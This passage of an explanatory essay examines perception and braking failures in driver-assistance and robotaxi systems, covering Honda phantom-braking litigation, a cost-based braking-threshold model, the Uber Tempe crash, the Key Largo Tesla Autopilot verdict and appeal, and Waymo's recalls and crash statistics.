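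Honda told the agency that some customers may have misunderstood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal operation. If it was normal, the owners were describing how the design worked, and calling it normal does little to defend that design.

Honda made a better version of the argument to a federal jury in California in March 2026, in a class action by more than 100,000 drivers. Its lawyer argued in closing that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective under industry standards either, according to Law360's case page, *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*. *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, from a car-complaints website, adds that Honda pointed to the warnings in its manuals and to the rear-end collisions that an imperfect system still prevents. The verdict was only a partial win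 for Honda, despite that title. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the jurors rejected the contract claims but deadlocked on a claim under California's consumer protection law.

Neither NHTSA case about Honda appears to have produced a recall or a closing notice by December 2026, but Honda did change the software. Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a service bulletin dated 24 July, offered new braking software for 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs because "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. Honda's recalls manager gave the same reason in a message to dealers, also titled *Product Update* (Blank, 2026). A week later, Honda reissued the bulletin, saying instead that it wanted to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows. The software version numbers stayed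 the same, so both versions of the bulletin describe the same fix. Honda never called it a recall, and the bulletin does not list the 2021 and 2022 models in NHTSA's investigation.

### The probability at which a car should brake

Suppose that, given everything its sensors have picked up, there is a probability $p$ that a real obstacle lies ahead of the car. If the car brakes, it does so needlessly with probability $1-p$, at a cost $C_{fa}$ for the false alarm. If it doesn't brake, it misses a real obstacle with probability $p$, at a cost $C_{miss}$. Braking is right when the expected cost of not braking is higher:

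$$p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{fa} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa}+C_{miss}}$$

Each cost here is the extra harm compared with doing the right thing in the same situation.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should then brake even when the road is 99.8% likely to be clear. A system that follows this rule will brake for a lot of shadows, so false alarms alone don't show a bad design.

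Real obstacles are also rare, so even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a real obstacle, and the detector catches 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in one clear scene in 10,000. In ten million scenes, the car would brake for 99 of the 100 real obstacles and brake for nothing about 1,000 times, or about ten false alarms for each correct one.

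When this detector signals an obstacle, the probability that the obstacle exists is therefore 99 in 1,099, or 9%. By the rule above, braking on the signal is still right if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm, as it surely does when the obstacle is a stopped lorry on a motorway.

Suppose the maker responds to complaints by raising the threshold. False alarms fall to a tenth of their previous number, but the detection rate drops from 99% to 90%. The table compares this with a better detector that cuts false alarms by as much while still detecting 99%. All the figures are invented.

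| Per ten million scenes | Obstacles braked for | Obstacles missed | False brakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Better detector | 99 | 1 | 100 |

Raising the threshold avoids 900 false brakings but adds nine misses, so it is worth doing only if a miss does less than 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The better detector is preferable however much harm each kind of error does. An owner would notice the same improvement from either change, since the nine extra misses are spread over ten million scenes and most drivers would never encounter one.

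The example also makes the detector look better than it would in real driving. If the software made a fresh decision ten times a second, one false alarm per 10,000 scenes would mean one about every 17 minutes, too often for buyers to accept. Requiring several detections in a row before braking removes momentary glitches, but a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one image tends to look like one in the next. Waiting also leaves the car less distance to brake.

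The harm from false alarms and misses varies. A false alarm does little harm if the car only eases off, but much more if it brakes hard with a lorry close behind. So the car can respond in stages, slowing slightly on weak evidence and braking hard on strong evidence.

The expected harm from a miss depends on whether someone is supervising. If an attentive driver would catch nine in ten of the obstacles that the system misses, the average harm from a miss falls to a tenth, and a braking threshold of 0.1% rises to about 1%. This is a sound reason for driver assistance to brake less readily than a driverless car, but only if the driver is watching.

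### Tempe, where the designers feared false alarms

Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had a human operator, and its designers relied heavily on that operator. The designers had some reason to worry about false alarms. According to the NTSB, in the year and a half before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test vehicles 25 times while the software was driving. Some of those collisions may not have followed a false alarm, but a car that brakes without reason is more likely to be hit from behind.

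The software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, the woman pushing the bicycle, because it couldn't classify her reliably. But several seconds of radar and lidar returns had made it nearly certain that something solid was on the road. Each time the label changed, the software dropped her tracking history, which was evidence of how she was moving regardless of the label.

Leaving out people who cross away from a crosswalk is like setting the base rate of such crossings to zero in the braking rule. No amount of evidence can then raise the probability of a crossing to the threshold, wherever the threshold is set. People cross roads between crosswalks every day, and Uber could have learned that without any testing.

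At Uber's 45 mph limit, the vehicle was about 24 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 29 metres to stop the vehicle, so the collision was unavoidable. But if the brakes had taken full effect at once, the vehicle would have hit her at about 18 mph, a speed pedestrians usually survive, whereas they often die at 40 mph. The designers reserved emergency braking for collisions it could prevent, so the software would not have braked hard even without the delay. That rule in effect treats all collisions as equally bad, whatever the impact speed.

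If the Uber vehicle had begun slowing from 45 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, it could have braked about as gently as a driver approaching a red light (2 metres per second squared) and stopped roughly 11 metres short of her. Braking hard at that point would have been an overreaction, because she wasn't yet in the vehicle's path. Slowing gently for an unidentified object moving about on a dark road would have added a few seconds to the trip.

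The software sounded no alert until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had little chance to use the delay. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had done little to make sure that operators stayed attentive, although the delay made sense only if they did.

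The vehicle was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but it was selling this system to ordinary drivers, so the false alarms must have been tolerable.

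### When the threshold is the defect, and when it is an excuse

A threshold implies a judgement about costs, and an investigator can work backwards from it. If a car brakes only when the probability of an obstacle exceeds $p^*$, its makers have in effect decided that

$$\frac{C_{miss}}{C_{fa}} = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*}$$

A braking threshold of 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while a threshold of 50% implies that they are equally bad. The 50% threshold would be hard to defend in a system that has to stop for pedestrians, and it could fairly be called a defective design even if the perception model is excellent.

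However, the confidence threshold set in the software may differ from the actual probability of an obstacle at which the car brakes. A learned model might assign a score of 0.5 to detections that are real 5% of the time, or 95%. To find the actual probability, an investigator would have to collect scenes that scored close to the threshold and count how many contained an obstacle. Few people outside the company could do this.

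A fixed braking threshold can also be a poor design because it is the same on an empty road and a crowded one, and so fails to use information the car already has. If the car's sensors cover the road behind, the software can check whether braking would endanger anyone and adjust the threshold accordingly. Otherwise, a designer can still make the threshold depend on speed.

For a given detector, reducing misses increases false alarms and vice versa, as the first two rows of the table show. This is the usual defence of either error, but it fails if the maker could have used a better detector. The complaint is then about the sensor or model that made the trade-off so severe. Courts in product liability cases apply a similar test when they require a reasonable alternative design.

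An extra sensor can be that alternative. Suppose the original detector in the table uses only a camera, and a radar catches 95% of obstacles but raises a false alarm in one clear scene in 100. If the two sensors make mistakes independently, braking only when both detect an obstacle would catch about 94 of the 100 obstacles and cut false brakings from 1,000 to 10. The designer could recover some of the five lost detections by letting the camera alone trigger braking when its evidence is very strong. In practice, the gain from adding radar would be smaller, because the same difficult scene can cause errors in both sensors.

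The evidence on whether radar prevents unexpected braking is mixed. NHTSA found that Tesla's reports showed "some behavior that aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. That counts against Musk's argument that radar added more noise than information. But the reports later declined even though Tesla had not brought radar back. Honda's owners evidently experienced unexpected braking in cars with both sensors. *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a copy of NHTSA's summary on the same car-complaints website, lists both the camera and the radar among the components involved.

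Software can also improve a detector, and Honda's update takes a technician about 18 minutes to install. If it reduces false braking without reducing detection, then preventing collisions did not require the earlier false alarms. That would not show that Honda could have written the same software in 2017, when the first of these cars went on sale. Honda has not published any test of whether the updated cars still brake for everything they should.

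The same test is missing for Tesla. To show that its 2022 updates improved the detector, Tesla would have to run the old and new software on the same recordings, with real obstacles as well as shadows, and report both false alarms and misses. In the glare and fog case, NHTSA came close to this by requesting Tesla's changes to false detections. But the request goes back only to April 2023, so it leaves out the two updates that preceded the fall in phantom-braking complaints.

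## The Key Largo crash, and what a jury can call a design defect

NHTSA closed the phantom-braking case with about 25,900 reports and no known collision. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a single crash, in which a Tesla using Autopilot killed one person and severely injured another. The jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. US courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design was defective, and a design that makes a given perception error can pass one test and fail the other.

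### Consumer expectations, and risk against utility

Both tests come from the Restatements, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. Under the older test, from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a design is defective if the product does not perform "as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" when it is used as intended or misused in a way the maker could reasonably foresee.

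The newer test is in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test, because the jury weighs the risk that the alternative removes against everything the alternative costs. In rough terms, the maker should have adopted it if

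$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > B$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of an accident with the existing design, $p_1$ the probability with the alternative, $L$ the harm from an accident, and $B$ the cost of the alternative, including any new dangers it creates. Suppose that better automatic braking would prevent one crash per 100,000 cars, and that each crash does $10 million of harm. The improvement is then worth $100 per car. If it adds $40 of hardware and $30 of harm from false braking, the maker should have adopted it. If the false braking does $90 of harm, the maker was right to leave it out. (These figures are invented, and juries rarely get such clean ones.)

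If a car fails to detect a stopped lorry in daylight, the consumer-expectations test doesn't require the injured person to explain the error or show that anyone could have built a better detector. The jury only has to decide whether an ordinary driver would have expected the car to detect the lorry. The test suits learned models, whose errors are hard to trace, but it ignores how hard the task is for a machine. People recognise lorries without effort and tend to expect the same of a car. Their expectations also depend on what the maker has told them, so advertising can make a failure count as a defect when it would otherwise have been acceptable.

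Under the risk-utility test, the same miss is a defect only if a feasible design would have prevented it at an acceptable cost. The maker holds most of the technical evidence needed to prove that a better detector was feasible.

Florida allows either test. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the state's supreme court held that an injured person does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the Key Largo case to trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida relied on *Aubin* where the plaintiffs' technical evidence was weakest.

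### The crash on Card Sound Road

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a 2019 Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, an almost unlit two-lane rural road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which on that car combined lane-centring with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Because the road was not a highway, the cruise control was limited to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

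The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The Tesla went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

According to the car's records, it had detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not sound an alarm or brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a message on the screen, with no stated cause.

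Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, found that the car had detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. An expert for Tesla, Ryan Harrington, later recreated the scene on a test track, with the Tahoe about 42 metres past the sign. On those figures, the car was about 103 metres from the Tahoe when it detected the sign, or 3.7 seconds away at 62 mph. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to an alarm and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped in about 97 metres. That leaves very little margin for a man with his head down, but even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

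Much of the failure therefore came after detection, as it did in Tempe, but some of it may have been in detection itself. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who also testified for the plaintiffs, thought the car had probably failed to brake because of the Tahoe's angle, the lighting, visual noise, missing lane information and its own speed. His account could describe a detection too weak to trigger braking. Tesla said it had designed the automatic braking for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that a stationary vehicle seen from the side was outside that design.

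### The theories that went to trial

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case before trial. In June 2025, she let three theories of defective design go to the jury.

| Theory | What the plaintiffs' experts said Tesla should have done | Was it available in 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Block Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | Yes, General Motors did so |
| Supervision | Monitor the driver's face, and suspend inattentive drivers for a week | Disputed |
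| Braking | Sound an alarm or brake once the car detected the obstacles | The experts named no car that would have stopped |

The theory about roads was that Tesla let drivers use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, outside its operational design domain. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, and that drivers should not use it where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. Card Sound Road had both, along with cross traffic and parked vehicles, but drivers could still turn Autosteer on there. The car had data on the road type, which it had used to set the 45 mph limit. One of Tesla's own experts admitted that the company could have confined Autopilot to its design domain, and the NTSB had recommended this to Tesla and five other carmakers after investigating a fatal crash in 2016.

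Cummings connected this theory to perception. She understood the manual to mean that Tesla labelled barriers for the vision system only on or near freeways and highways, which would leave Autopilot effectively blind to them elsewhere. If so, Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where it knew the system was likely to miss barriers. That is a good general reason to restrict Autopilot, but it explains little about the Key Largo crash, because the car did detect the Tahoe.

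The second theory was that Tesla supervised drivers too weakly. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Tesla argued that this method could not have mattered, because the sensor had registered McGee's hands in the last 20 seconds. Judge Bloom called this "precisely the problem", since McGee had a hand on the wheel but was not engaged in driving.

Tesla also had a record of McGee's inattention. After three warnings, a driver got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but shifting into park and back out counted as starting a new drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and on average he had Autopilot running again 2.5 minutes after each one. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second. Moore argued that a one-week suspension would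 either have kept Autopilot off that evening or have made McGee more careful to avoid being suspended.

The braking theory was the closest to a complaint about perception, and it had the weakest support. Moore never firmly concluded that the automatic emergency braking should have activated, and Cummings left its redesign to Tesla's engineers. Under a strict risk-utility test, the lack of an alternative design might have ended this theory before trial. Judge Bloom allowed it to go to trial because, under *Aubin*, it was enough that a reasonable consumer might have expected the car to warn or brake. McGee had testified that he thought Autopilot "would stop and not hit" a parked car.

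Tesla responded with tests by Harrington, who had a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo approach the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph at night. Tesla said that no car of that model year would have avoided the crash. Judge Bloom allowed the night tests but excluded an earlier set, done at 25 mph in daylight, because it was too unlike the collision. All the test cars had their driver assistance switched off, so the comparison was fair only if McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot, which the two sides disputed.

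The plaintiffs also argued that mistakes in developing AI could count as manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from the maker's plan. Judge Bloom rejected the argument because nothing suggested that McGee's Autopilot departed from Tesla's intended design. The ruling is important for learned perception because a trained model's errors are copied into every car that runs it, and there is no detailed specification that any one car could depart from. In Florida, an injured person will therefore usually have to challenge the design.

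A claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers also went to trial. The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so the judge treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual did mention these risks, but McGee had never read it, and Cummings testified that it was difficult to find on the touchscreen.

### The verdict

On 1 August 2025, after a two-week trial, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with both plaintiffs. Tesla had settled with many earlier plaintiffs, but Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot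 crash* (2026) reports that it turned down a $60 million settlement in this case.

Some headlines, including those listed on Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* page, put the verdict at $329 million because they include McGee's share. If Tesla's $42.6 million is 33% of the compensation, the full compensation is about $129 million, and adding the punitive damages gives $329 million.

It is less clear which theory persuaded the jury. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, says the jurors agreed with all three. Tesla has asked for a new trial if even one theory lacks enough evidence, which suggests the jurors may not have had to specify which they accepted. Either way, two of the three theories would stand even if the car's perception had been as good as anyone could build in 2019. The verdict is therefore weak authority for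 the idea that failing to detect a vehicle is in itself a defect.

### Whether a supervising driver excuses the failure

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) described him as "reckless in the extreme" and argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go. Much of the evidence supported this defence. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

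The general form of the argument is that a driver assistance system may miss things because somebody else is watching. If the system mishandles a share $m$ of hazards and the driver catches a share $s$ of those, the share that neither catches is

$$m\,(1-s)$$

If a system mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and the driver catches 90% of its mistakes, one hazard in 10,000 goes uncorrected. Supervision therefore makes the system safer, and it would be unreasonable to judge the system as if it drove alone.

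But the maker influences $s$ as well as $m$. Suppose that an improved system mishandles only one hazard in 2,000, and that drivers come to trust it so much that they catch only half of its mistakes. Then one hazard in 4,000 gets past both the system and the driver, which is two and a half times as many as before, although the perception is twice as good. These figures are invented, but the NTSB's chair had warned that a system that seems highly reliable can make its operator complacent. A maker that defends its system's misses by arguing that the driver should catch them therefore has to show that its design keeps the driver watching.

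Judge Bloom reasoned similarly. She wrote that an injury can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design led drivers, and McGee in particular, to rely on it too much. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. He could believe both, just as a captain who is responsible for a ship may still expect the first mate to steer around a rock.

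The evidence that Autopilot caused McGee's inattention was weaker. Cummings had no study showing that Autopilot users look away or reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. She conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Other people have run the same stop sign in cars that don't have it. But according to the log, McGee used Autopilot for 84 to 91% of his driving time and received a warning about every 10 miles. Someone steering for himself could hardly have taken his hands off the wheel that often without leaving the lane.

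McGee's foot on the accelerator also matters, though perhaps less than Tesla claimed. About a minute before the crash, the system displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Yet he never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way, and both sides accepted that Autopilot was still at least partly engaged. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a clearer case, in which a Model 3 hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. It's reasonable for a car to treat that as a command, but a driver who presses lightly to go a bit faster isn't asking the car to ignore a parked vehicle.

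A driver who ignores the manual has at least been told the terms, but Benavides and Angulo were standing by the road and had not agreed to supervise anything. Dividing the fault let the jury consider the driver's conduct without making it a complete defence for the manufacturer against the people he hit.

### The recall of December 2023

Four years after the crash, Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot because of how the system supervised drivers. NHTSA had been investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. The agency focused on driver supervision rather than on why the cars failed to detect the vehicles, and concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". It found the checks on drivers too weak for a system that took over much of the driving and was easy to switch on.

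NHTSA and the plaintiffs thus made much the same complaint. In its glare and fog investigation, the agency has again focused on what the driver knew and when, but the fault it alleges there is the lack of a warning about the cameras.

The recall changed driver monitoring but did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. In effect, Tesla acted on the plaintiffs' second theory but not the first. Cummings said the new rules would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been under suspension that day. Tesla told the court there was no evidence that a week's suspension would change how people drive. Judge Bloom replied that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension and could hardly claim not to have considered the safety benefit.

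That is a fair point about whether suspensions work, but it shows less about the car Tesla sold in 2019. A Florida statute requires the jury to consider the state of technical knowledge when the product was made. A suspension was probably feasible then, since it needs no new sensor, and the NTSB had already recommended better ways to detect inattention. The stronger objection is that the suspension may not have been enough. NHTSA later opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, and counted 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy.

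### What Tesla and its supporters say on appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

One objection is that a maker has no duty to adopt nonstandard features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that ordinary consumers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they used Autopilot, monitor them with a camera, or brake for hazards outside its lane. The groups add that braking for such hazards would have caused more phantom braking.

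Judge Bloom answered that meeting industry standards is evidence of a sound design but does not prove it. If every manufacturer leaves out a cheap precaution, all their products may be defective. The point about phantom braking is serious, but it applies only to the braking theory, because blocking Autopilot on a rural road does not make a car brake for shadows. Some drivers would lose a feature they value there, but Tesla's manual had told them not to use it on such roads.

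The Chamber's argument about consumers is also weaker than it looks, because it is about components, while the legal test concerns how safely the whole product performs. A buyer who has never heard of geofencing may still expect a car not to hit a parked one. Elon Musk encouraged that expectation in September 2016, when he said that the car would brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", whether or not the vision system recognised it. Tesla objects that the trial dwelt too much on Musk and that his statements were about the future, but this statement was about the radar already in the car.

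A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany supports both sides. Of 675 drivers, 47 (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. That is enough to worry a safety engineer, but too few to represent the ordinary consumer. However, people who know that a car doesn't drive itself can still expect it to brake for a large obstacle.

Tesla's challenge to the expert evidence may be its best route to a new trial. Tesla argues that Moore and Cummings speculated about the defects and about what McGee would have done with a different system. Moore's "empirical study" of week-long suspensions consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Judge Bloom agreed that this was not really an empirical study, but held that an engineer may rely on experience and that the law requires reliable methods, not certainty. She excluded Moore's opinions on driver training and the risks of unfinished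 "beta" software because he had not explained them, but left Tesla to expose other weaknesses in cross-examination. Tesla replies that, under the notes to a 2023 change in the federal rules, a judge may not admit evidence based on a flawed method and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

Tesla and the Chamber also warn that the verdict will discourage carmakers from adding safety technology, because a maker that offers some assistance becomes liable for not offering more. This might well be true of automatic emergency braking, which is a reason to be wary of the third theory. The argument is less convincing for the rest of Autopilot, because Tesla's manual describes the cruise control as a "comfort and convenience" feature and states that it is not a collision avoidance system.

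The punitive damages look the most vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law group supporting Tesla, notes that the case was tried only on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in a case over another Autopilot crash, on facts that Tesla calls materially identical. According to the law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence side, Judge Bloom let the jury decide because she found that Tesla's marketing, combined with the evidence on design and warnings, could show that the company had consciously disregarded a known risk.

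Tesla also disputes the amount of punitive damages. It says that state law caps them at three times the compensation awarded against it, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limits them here to the amount of that compensation, about $43 million. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap. Capping the damages would not change the jury's finding on the design.

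The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, a month after the supporting briefs arrived, and there appears to have been no decision by early December. If the Eleventh Circuit rules on the design claims, its reasoning could matter well beyond Florida. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, plaintiffs could cite General Motors as an example for the theory about roads, but they would have no car to cite for the braking theory.

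## Waymo's recalls, and whether a good average excuses a specific failure

The Key Largo jury could put most of the fault on George McGee because he should have been watching the road, but a Waymo robotaxi has no supervising driver to share the blame. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, owns the cars, writes their software and operates them. Its main defence is that, on average, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Even so, Waymo has filed at least eight recalls since February 2024, most of them over a few events that injured nobody.

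### What Waymo recalled

A recall begins with a Part 573 report, in which the manufacturer tells NHTSA what is wrong, how many vehicles have the fault and what the company will do about it. The table draws on six of Waymo's Part 573 reports and, for November 2026, on press coverage.

| Filed | Problem | Cars | Known events | Kind of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Pickup towed at an angle | 444 | 2 collisions | Prediction | Software |
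| June 2024 | Utility pole | 672 | 1 collision | Perception, map | Software and maps |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Perception or response | Software |
| Dec 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Prediction, planning | Software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 event | Planning | Limits on driving, final fix to follow |
| July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Perception, planning or both | Software and operating changes |
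| Nov 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 events | Perception, planning | No freeway driving, final fix to follow |
| Nov 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision | Unclear | Software |

The utility pole crash is the clearest perception failure. In May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explained that its perception system could give such an object a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The crash also required that the map have no hard road edge in front of the pole, that the pole be in the car's intended path, and that there be nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. Although all four conditions had to be met, poles in alleys are common. In his blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman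 found "no apparent extenuating circumstances". He guessed that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, which would mean the crash exposed a gap in how Waymo tested pulling over.

Waymo's collisions with a towed pickup were a failure of prediction. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's software could misjudge where a vehicle towed this way would go next. One Waymo clipped the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare" but filed a recall after five discussions with NHTSA.

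That second collision is a good reason to be careful with the word "rare". Two cars running the same software will probably make the same mistake behind the same odd load, which two human drivers probably would not. A car is very unlikely to meet such a load, but it may be almost certain to fail when it does.

Waymo's school-bus recall began with a routine software update in August 2025, which introduced a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing. One car did this in Austin, Texas, while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US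 Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says the cars recognised the bus but wrongly prioritised getting out of its way.

The flood recall also involved planning. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described an unoccupied car on a 40 mph road that detected water too deep to cross, slowed down but kept driving.

Collisions with chains and gates are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the barrier "or" how it responded, and Waymo did not say how many collisions had each cause. A chain across a driveway is thin and reflects little laser light, so missing one is easier to excuse than hitting a pole. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed the directions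 of an officer controlling traffic until something briefly hid the officer from view. If the car then discarded the officer's instruction, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding earlier information about a pedestrian.

The recall test covers a vehicle's performance as a whole, so the kind of failure makes no difference to it. But the kind of failure does limit the excuses Waymo can make, because the company can't argue that floodwater is hard to detect when its car detected it.

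### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones. The road authorities had planned these closures, so a better feed of roadworks data might have kept the cars out even when they failed to recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven more Waymos drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May entries to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving, started updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

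NHTSA had already noted Waymos entering construction zones when it opened an investigation in May 2024. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency closed the investigation after 14 months without further action, citing two of Waymo's recalls and its own analysis of the data.

The June software did not solve the problem either. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition was still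 part of the problem.

The next day, a Waymo came up behind police cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the recall on 19 November. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent fix.

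Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the eleven autumn events, but the department had good reason to act without waiting for one. Road workers stand in a closed lane because they trust the closure to keep traffic out. Once a car enters at speed, they depend entirely on its ability to detect and avoid them, which is normally the backup. By contrast, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past school buses. That lowers the risk, but the car may have very little time to react if a child steps out from behind a bus.

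### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's figures are impressive. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that Waymo's analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Rivers gives the company's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer. The calculation behind such figures is simple in outline:

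$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{N_W / M_W}{N_H / M_H}$$

$N_W$ is the number of injury crashes involving a Waymo, whoever was at fault, and $M_W$ is the number of driverless miles. $N_H$ and $M_H$ are the corresponding crash and mile counts for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates.

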